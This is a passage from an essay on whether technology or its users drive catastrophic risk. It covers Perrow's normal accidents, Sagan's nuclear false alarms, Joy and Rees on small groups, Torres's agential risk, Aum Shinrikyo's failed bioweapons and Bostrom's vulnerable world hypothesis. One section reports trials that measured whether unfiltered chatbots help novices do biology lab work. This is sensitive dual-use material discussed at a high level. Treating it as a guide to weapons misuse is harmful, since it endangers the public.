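Pitt may well be right that technology is value-neutral, but a neutral technology can still be dangerous, as von Neumann held. In August 2020 about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertilizer ingredient, exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. Pitt could fairly ask which officials had left it in a warehouse for six years. Identifying them would show who was responsible, but it would give no reason to expect officials elsewhere to be more careful. Pitt's neutrality argument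 is therefore about blame, and someone who accepts it can still hold the technology-centred view of risk.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that technologies don't develop along a path set by what works best, because social groups disagree about what "working" means. To study a technology, they identified the groups that cared about it, asked what problem each group wanted it to solve, and followed the groups until they settled on a design.

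Their example was the bicycle. Young men in the 1870s admired the high-wheeled penny-farthing partly because it was dangerous, which was why many women and older men would not ride it, so it was a different machine to each group. The air-filled tyre of 1888 was meant to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not regard as a problem, and onlookers laughed at how the tyre looked. Once riders who used it began to win races, sporting cyclists accepted it as a way to go faster. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres prevailed in the 1890s, after two decades in which the outcome was far from obvious.

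Dafoe accepts most such histories but thinks they examine their subject too closely to reveal long-run patterns. He compares their writers to scientists who explain waves by the wind or by thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague for claiming that the Moon moves the sea. The bicycle story even includes some of the mechanism he proposes, since the air tyre won people over by winning races. Because bicycles do not decide wars, people could argue about them for twenty years without serious consequences.

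But social choices also shape weapons. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie showed that American nuclear missiles became more accurate as a result of long disputes over strategy and money, not through some natural progression. The navy first built submarine missiles that were accurate enough to hit cities, while parts of the air force wanted the greater precision needed to hit Soviet missile silos. Competition with Moscow pushed the United States to have nuclear missiles but did not determine what kind. The kind mattered because missiles that can destroy silos give the other side a reason to fire first.

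Technological determinism also faces a political objection. Dotson (2015) treats its antidemocratic slant as well established, and examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. People who believe that nothing can stop a technology have no reason to vote on it, and their inaction can help make the belief true. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history should know where they will meet resistance, so that they can work where their effort will have lasting results. This is sensible advice, provided that they do not assume countries acting together have as little choice as one acting alone. A government that is afraid to stop developing a technology by itself might still agree to stop if its rivals do too.

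### Normal accidents

The machines in these theories mostly do what their designers intended, but the sociologist Charles Perrow studied machines that did not. He began with Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid one of the warning lights. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to lower it, then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close.

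Cooling water escaped for more than two hours while a gauge seemed to show that the reactor system had too much water. The operators' training had warned them against overfilling, so they cut back the emergency supply that would have protected the core, and about half of the core melted. Each failure was minor, and each decision made some sense to the people making it.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that systems with two features will produce accidents however well people run them. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people have no time to work out what is wrong. A university is complex, but its problems can wait a few days, while a dam is tightly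 coupled but fairly easy to understand. Perrow thought that nuclear plants and nuclear weapons had both features. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

The two features also require conflicting kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, but operators of a tightly coupled one must carry out fixed procedures immediately. Perrow did not think any organization could fully meet both requirements.

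Extra safeguards may not solve the problem. Suppose that each of two backup pumps fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail one time in a million. But if something disables both at once, such as a worker closing their valves, and this happens one time in ten thousand, the risk is about a hundred times higher. A third pump on the same pipework would hardly help, and it would add another valve that someone could leave closed. Safeguards can also cause accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, engineers added metal plates as a safety measure late in the design. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

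Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which puts him firmly on the technology-centred side. But he did not think that every disaster was a normal accident, meaning one that would happen even under good managers. He attributed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India and the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* largely to managers who put production ahead of safety, and better managers could have prevented both.

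### Sagan's test

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, had noticed that some organizations run hazardous systems with remarkably few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and American aircraft carriers, where planes land within a minute or so of one another on a moving deck covered with fuel and weapons. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing if he sees something wrong. Decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, then return to the normal chain of command when it is over. The crews train constantly, check one another's work and treat small errors as warnings. The researchers' view, which became known as high-reliability theory, was that careful organization can make up for dangerous technology.

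Each side could cite organizations that supported its theory. The political scientist Scott Sagan chose American nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's theory, because more than forty years without an accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war seemed to favour high-reliability theory. If the Berkeley researchers were right, Sagan should find few serious close calls and an organization that learned from each one, whereas Perrow's theory implied many close calls with bizarre causes. Sagan reported in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that declassified documents and interviews fitted Perrow's theory better.

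One of his cases took place on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it rang the bell ordering fighter planes armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots had been told that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. The Duluth base then reported the mistake, and an officer at Volk Field drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop the planes.

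A more serious alarm came on 9 November 1979, when screens at the air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Within minutes officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing.

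The air force built a separate centre for testing, so that simulations would no longer run on the live computers. On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the cause was a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar. The headquarters constantly sent out messages to prove that its communication lines were working. These had the same form as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The air force had learned from the previous failure, but this one arose in a message that existed only as a safeguard.

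Sagan's most disturbing example was a plane crash that could have caused a false alarm. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs in the air near Thule in Greenland, the site of a radar station that watched for Soviet missiles. If contact with the station broke off, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on board, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs blew up and scattered plutonium. If the plane had hit the station and one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, American commanders would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber at once, and might well have taken this for the start of a Soviet attack.

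La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had never claimed that good organizations could rule out accidents, and had only tried to explain how some of them did so well. They could also point out that people caught every one of these errors in time. This objection is hard to answer, because the same false alarm can be evidence that a safety system worked or that a disaster nearly happened. Sagan's records show what went wrong, but not how likely each alarm was to end in war, and the total risk depends on that likelihood. Twenty alarms with a 1 per cent chance each would give a total risk of about 18 per cent, but with a 0.1 per cent chance each the total would be about 2 per cent.

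Kinder leaders would not have prevented the faulty chip or the badly wired alarm, but they would have changed how officers interpreted the alarms. American officers do not start up their bombers when they see an unexpected British rocket. An accident in a warning system can start a nuclear war only if people already believe that an enemy might attack. The danger Sagan studied therefore requires both a complicated system and a hostile relationship, whereas a reactor can melt down without any hostility.

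### How much was luck

Scholars still disagree about why none of these incidents led to war. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House study by Patricia Lewis and three colleagues, examined 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used and found that individuals' judgment, sometimes against procedure, had often been decisive. One of those colleagues, Benoît Pelopidas, argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that officials and scholars overestimate how well governments controlled past crises because they treat a good outcome as proof of good control. Bruno Tertrais disagreed in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017), which reviewed more than thirty supposed close calls and concluded that cautious leaders and sound procedures had kept the world from ever coming very near to nuclear use.

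The absence of a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 can't settle this. Even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, which few people would call safe, the world would have had a fair chance of avoiding one for 77 years. The record is also biased, since historians could hardly have written these studies if one of the alarms had led to a full-scale war.

The best-known false alarm shows how hard it is to separate luck from control. On 26 September 1983, a few weeks after the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Their sensors had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he could not be certain. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and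 he did not trust the new satellite system. Tertrais's side can point out that a report of an attack would not have launched anything by itself, because Soviet commanders would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm it. But Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought the outcome might have been different if one of them had been on duty. There is no reason to think that such a colleague would have wanted a war any more than he did.

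## From 2000: mass destruction within reach of small groups

Only a few governments could have started the war that Petrov's satellites seemed to detect. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and making either one requires large plants that are hard to hide. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the American computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) argued that this kind of protection would not last. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded, and published the essay in *Wired*, a magazine that usually welcomed new technology.

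Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single germ that doubles twenty times becomes more than a million, so an attacker could do enormous damage without large resources. Joy thought these technologies would require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so anyone with the right knowledge could use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected accidents as well as attacks.

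Joy had been reading Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed only three people in 17 years but had seriously injured a friend of Joy's. He also remembered a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague. In an early version of the malicious-few claim, Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had trained as a mathematician.

Joy went too far in saying that knowledge alone would be enough. Someone can read how a surgeon removes an appendix and still be unable to do it. Scientists call the missing skill tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down. Nanotechnology has also been a poor example so far, since nobody has built a molecular machine that copies itself in the open. But living things already copy themselves, so biology has become the main test of Joy's argument.

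### Rees's bet against Pinker

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave a similar warning in *Our Final Century* (2003). According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre he co-founded, the book put humanity's chance of surviving past 2100 at 50 per cent because of uncontrolled scientific advance.

Rees had already offered a bet on a narrower claim. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would produce a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. Ostertag quotes his definitions in *All We Have Is Each Other*. Bioerror meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack, and casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment. Rees's book referred to a million people killed, as *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* (Hennessy's View)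 shows, so the bet's wording was easier to satisfy.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written two books on the historical decline of violence and other misfortunes, took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), a joint article by the two men, set out both arguments. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He added that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to ruin complicated plots. Rees replied that a single success would be too many if the damage spread around the world.

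Rees agreed with Pinker that governments and most terrorists would hold back from releasing a disease, since nobody can predict where it will go. He feared a loner who thought the planet had too many people and didn't care which of them died. Such a person would be hard to stop because biology uses small, ordinary equipment, and Rees thought governments could enforce rules on it worldwide no better than they enforce drug laws. He also pointed to the falling cost of the tools. The first human genome cost about $3 billion to sequence, and by 2021 a laboratory could sequence one for less than $1,000.

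Then Covid-19 caused far more casualties than the bet required. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, Rees and Pinker agreed to wait for better evidence. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, explains that they took this criterion from a question on a forecasting site. The question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved "No", so Pinker won under the agreed criterion.

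The result is very weak evidence about where the virus came from. Ridley, who believes it came from a laboratory, quotes Pinker as putting the probability of that at 0.6 shortly before Pinker won, and Rees also thought a laboratory origin had become more likely. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a new CIA assessment that favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence, based on a review of existing intelligence. But in Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on the virus's origins wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

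Even a clear win for Rees would not have shown that lone fanatics are dangerous, because the bet also counted errors. If the virus did escape from a laboratory, the people who let it out were probably trying to prevent pandemics. Pinker's win isn't much evidence of safety either, because 18 years could pass without such an event even if the yearly risk were serious. The same is true of the decades without a nuclear war.

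### Who would push the button

Joy and Rees wrote mostly about what a destructive person could do. The philosopher Émile Torres complained that scholars had studied the weapons closely but lumped together the people who might use them as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) proposed studying the "agent-tool coupling", the combination of a dangerous technology and someone who might use it, on purpose or by mistake.

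Torres asked readers to imagine two worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, who are peaceful and compassionate. The inhabitants of World Y are warlike but have only one such technology. Y is more likely to destroy itself, so counting weapons would give the wrong answer about which world is more dangerous. This thought experiment is close to a substitution test applied to a whole planet, and it seems to favour the actor-centred view.

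Torres noted, though, that an agent can cause a catastrophe either deliberately ("terror") or by accident ("error"). The inhabitants of X have little to fear from terror, but they can still make errors, and many more people could destroy the world by accident than would ever want to.

For terror, Torres imagined a button that would end the world and asked who would push it. Anyone who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death too. That rules out nearly all governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and then live in it, or at least have their people live in it. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), a shorter article from the same year, gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could hardly have united Ireland by destroying global society.

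Torres's remaining types include apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved, and ecoterrorists, some of whom might want humanity gone for the sake of other species. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is only about reducing suffering, and a few of them might conclude that the surest way to do this is to kill everyone. "Idiosyncratic" agents have private grievances. Torres's examples include the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, and Marvin Heemeyer, a welder who lost a zoning dispute and in 2004 drove an armoured bulldozer through the buildings of his Colorado town. Heemeyer killed only himself, so he is a model for someone who might want to wreck civilization without wanting anyone dead. The list also includes superintelligent machines.

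The list helps rule people out but is less useful for estimating risk, because it doesn't show how many such people there are, and most of those in Torres's examples never had the chance to act on a global scale. A school shooter who wants to kill everyone in the building may or may not want to kill everyone on Earth. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would have pushed a button to do so, which is plausible but impossible to verify.

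For error, Torres gave a calculation. Suppose that 500 people out of 10 billion each have a button that would destroy civilization, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of pushing it by accident in a given decade. The chance that one person avoids the mistake is 0.99, so if the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 500 avoid it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7 per cent:

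1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

In Torres's example, 500 people each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of accidentally pressing a button that would end civilization. Civilization would then have about a 99 per cent chance of ending within the decade. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure. If each person's chance were one in a million, the total would be only 0.05 per cent. Torres also saw no sign that better people make fewer mistakes, so giving the buttons to better people would not reduce the danger unless they decided to get rid of them.

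### A model of access and intent

The same approach works for deliberate attacks. The expected number of successful attacks each year is a product of three quantities:

rate = people able × yearly share willing × chance of success

Suppose that a million people are able to attempt a global biological attack, that one in a million of them tries each year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected rate of successful attacks is then 0.1 a year. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success over a period is 1 − e^(−rate × years), or about 63 per cent over ten years. The assumed figures are made up and are useful only for showing how changing one of them affects the result.

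| People able | Share willing each year | Chance of success | Rate per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1% |

When access spreads to ten times as many people, a catastrophe becomes almost certain unless one of the other factors falls. If only intent can change, the share of people willing to attack must fall to a tenth to keep the risk the same. If the number of people able to attack doubles every five years, the share who are willing must halve in the same time.

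Pinker reported in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that homicide rates in European countries fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. That impressive change in human behaviour took about five hundred years. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about three-millionfold in two decades. Sequencing a genome is very different from making a weapon, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to imagine moral improvement keeping up with a technology spreading at even a small fraction of that speed. An actor-centred policy would therefore have to rely on controlling access to the technology to keep dangerous people away from it.

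The physician John Sotos published a more formal version of the model in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019). He wanted to know how long a civilization with advanced biology would last, partly to explain why astronomers have not heard from any others. His model's two parameters are the number of people or groups able to end their civilization and the yearly probability that each of them does so. The average lifetime is less than one divided by the product of the two. The yearly probability combines willingness and success, so the first row of the table corresponds to a million people with a one-in-ten-million chance each, and a lifetime of ten years at most. Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people might have the skills. Even with optimistic assumptions about their behaviour, he calculated that human civilization's median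 survival time was decades to centuries.

Sotos's conclusion is only as reliable as the second parameter, for which there are no data because nobody has yet ended a civilization. He also had to assume that publishing in the relevant field is a reasonable indicator of the ability to destroy one, though most biologists probably don't think they could.

Both models also treat each person's decision as independent of everyone else's, which is doubtful. People copy one another, so attempts may come in clusters. If the long-run average were still one success per decade, but successes came ten at a time about once a century, the chance of at least one in a given decade would be about 10 per cent instead of 63. A failed attack, or one that killed thousands, would also probably lead governments to restrict materials and watch laboratories more closely, which would lower the rate afterwards. Assuming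 independence therefore tends to make the models too pessimistic.

The models could also underestimate the risk, because they are based on the assumption that people able to cause mass destruction are no more likely than anyone else to be willing to do it. Someone who already wants to kill millions has a reason to get scientific training or to recruit people who have it, as one group did, although such long training may screen out the most unstable people.

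### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, who preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. It had a great deal of money and thousands of members, including science graduates. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital.

The movement had tried biological weapons first. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), which describes years of failure. In 1990 members sprayed what they believed to be botulinum toxin from vehicles, apparently without harming anyone. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of their building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later found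 that the strain was one used to vaccinate animals.

These failures support Pinker's point about incompetence. Aum had far more money and privacy than a loner would, and the police left it alone for years, yet its biological programme achieved nothing. The failures don't prove that the chance of success is tiny, because the same small team kept making the same kinds of mistake, so its attempts were closer to one long experiment than to a series of separate ones. Danzig and colleagues found that the group had an easier time with chemical weapons than with biological ones, but a nerve agent lacks the ability to reproduce, which is what Joy feared.

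Scholars disagree about whether Aum, the standard example of a group that wanted to kill everyone, really had that aim. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued in *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999) that Asahara wanted to bring about the end of the world himself. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who also interviewed members, concluded that they expected others to start the war and hoped to survive it and rebuild. This disagreement matters less for planetary risk than for extinction, since a movement that expects to survive may be quite willing to kill most other people.

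Gary Ackerman and Zachary Kallenborn searched the literature in 2023 for groups with both the motive and the means to cause human extinction, and found none. Some had the motive but lacked the means to do it directly. The actor-centred side would predict this, and so would Joy for a world where the technology had not yet spread. It is still unclear whether new tools will supply the competence that Aum lacked.

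### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

AI is the obvious candidate for helping small groups cause mass destruction, because a chatbot can answer questions at any hour and as often as needed. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had outscored experts on written biology tests by 2025. But these tests don't show whether a beginner with a chatbot's help can do the work by hand.

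Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading LLMs of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, and received only safety training. They worked alone on five tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

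Only four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. Those with LLMs did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent), though that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

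If the same multiplier applied to the whole chance of success in the first row of the table, the ten-year figure would be about 75 per cent at 1.4, 52 per cent at the low end of this range and 93 per cent at the high end. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect from those models, at least for people like the participants, but it cannot distinguish a modest danger from none. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how AI systems refuse dangerous requests, notes that the trial had little power to detect a difference because so many participants failed in both groups.

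The participants were also less determined than Aum's scientists and had only eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, people with LLMs had a lower opinion of the tools, while those without LLMs had become more convinced that they were missing something.

A lack of tacit knowledge may not be all that held the novices back. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the transcripts of the trial for SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the RAND research institute. They found that the LLMs had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. The 2026 models they tested were more accurate. If bad advice was part of what held the novices back, better models will remove that obstacle. It is unclear how much this will help, since novices must still carry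 out correct advice in the lab.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based work, giving some of them access to several LLMs of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. LLMs may therefore help a good deal with planning and analysis but much less with laboratory work, which would fit the earlier failures.

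Later trials have added little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. The trial compared Reflection's model with a rival, Kimi K3, so it could not measure how much AI helps beyond internet access, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection's own laboratory trials were at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence of real-world help mixed and warns that such studies go out of date quickly as models improve. Hong and colleagues' trial is still the best evidence on laboratory work, but the models it tested are now more than a year old.

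### Kemp's "agents of doom"

In *Agents of Doom* (2021), an article for BBC Future, the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp argued that a small number of powerful institutions, rather than fanatics, create most of the risk of global catastrophe. No individual can build a nuclear arsenal or noticeably change the climate through their way of life. Militaries, fossil fuel companies and large technology firms have the money and time to do such things, and the law often protects them. They keep the profits from activities that endanger everyone.

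Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson had reached a similar conclusion about biology in 2020, in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* They treated an attack as a chain of steps, from having the idea to spreading the disease, all of which have to work. If there are ten steps, an amateur with an even chance at each succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, while a state laboratory with a 90 per cent chance at each succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. One such laboratory is then as dangerous as about 350 amateurs who each make the same number of attempts. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that powerful actors were the greater risk for now, even though there are far fewer of them.

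The chain also shows why this could change. If better tools raised the amateur's chance of success at each step from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all ten would rise about sixfold. Small improvements at every step could matter more than a single breakthrough, and a trial that counts only finished work might miss them.

Kemp's view is actor-centred, but unlike Torres's actors, Kemp's oil executives and generals do not want the world to end. In legal terms, their fault is recklessness or oblique intent. Replacing them with well-meaning people would remove the conduct that depends on knowingly accepting damage, such as hiding evidence about the climate. It would do less to reduce the demand for fuel or the fear of a rival's army. Kemp's case is strong for nuclear war and climate change, where institutions own the means of destruction, but it is weaker against Joy and Rees, who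 wrote about what might happen once institutions no longer had a monopoly on those means.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, accepted much of this and proposed combining the two approaches. Torres also revised the earlier account by sorting dangerous people by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off a global or apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. People can have any of these aims for many reasons. The new scheme fits cases such as Aum better than the doomsday button did, because it includes people who would kill millions but hope to survive.

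The anthrax letters of 2001 show why neither approach is enough alone. Somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians that autumn, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker acted alone, but he did not need to learn how to make the spores from a chatbot or buy equipment in secret, because the army had trained him for years and given him access to the laboratory.

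## 2019: Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Even an attacker with a weapons laboratory needs skills that few people have. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what would happen if a discovery made mass destruction easy for almost anyone. He treated such a discovery as one of four ways technology might ruin civilization, and it is the only one that requires people who want that to happen.

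Bostrom pictured invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

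Bostrom illustrates a possible black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, a bomb requires no plutonium or enriched uranium, only a battery and a metal object between two sheets of glass.

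To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Suppose he had convinced President Roosevelt, and the government had closed every university physics department. Some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method for themselves. Once a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity among informers and police raids, and anyone caught with forbidden materials may be shot on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

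The scientists, politicians and public in this story are no worse than the real ones. Bostrom changed only a fact of physics, which nobody knew in advance or could have chosen.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

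Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918. The Great Depression reduced world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would justify drastic changes in government, and he thought the occasional destruction of whole regions would be enough.

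The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Every country bans murder, for example, and murders still happen.
- **Limited global governance.** No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
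- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely for money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The hypothesis therefore concerns a combination of technology and institutions, and someone with the actor-centred view could accept it and blame the institutions. Bostrom traces the "root cause" of the danger to weak policing and weak global governance, much as von Neumann called the world underorganized. But his argument usually counts as technology-centred because he expects technology to change much faster than institutions.

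### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom calls the "easy nukes" case a Type-1 vulnerability. It arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization. A technology that does more damage per attack can be harder to use and still qualify. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years if the same five people could produce a germ that kills billions.

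The danger here depends on intent to cause harm, which very few people have. As with terrorism in general, if everyone meant well, only accidents would remain. Replacing only governments with well-meaning people would achieve almost nothing, because the attackers are private individuals.

Bostrom's example of a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction, is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back, largely because submarines were so hard to find, so neither could gain much by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world where navies can easily track submarines, missile launches are hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion destroys other weapons over a wide area. The side that struck first would then survive fairly well, or might believe it would, while the other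 would be destroyed. Either government might attack out of fear, even if both preferred peace. The scenario has some basis in fact. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the American Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when the navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

The leaders in this scenario intend to destroy an enemy, but their motives are ordinary. Replacing them with well-meaning leaders would probably remove most of the risk, because well-meaning leaders would not want conquest and would have to be very frightened before they killed millions of foreigners to protect their own people. Bostrom similarly remarks that the ability to strike first safely would be far less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do.

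In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors have incentives to do a little damage, though none could do much alone. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". He takes a rise of about 3°C by 2100 as a typical forecast, and asks what would have happened if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the same emissions caused a rise of 15 or 20°C. Cheaper fossil fuels or costlier clean energy would have made the problem worse still. Most people who heat their homes already mean no harm, so replacing everyone with well-meaning people would help only to the extent that the new people were willing to pay to avoid the warming.

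The remaining case, Type-0, involves a hidden danger in the technology. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment sets off a reaction that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have studied this possibility and found the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake, as the yield calculation for Castle Bravo did. This risk remains under the substitution test. The experimenters have taken ordinary care and believe the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and well-meaning people with the same information would also go ahead.

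### Why a known risk belongs in another category

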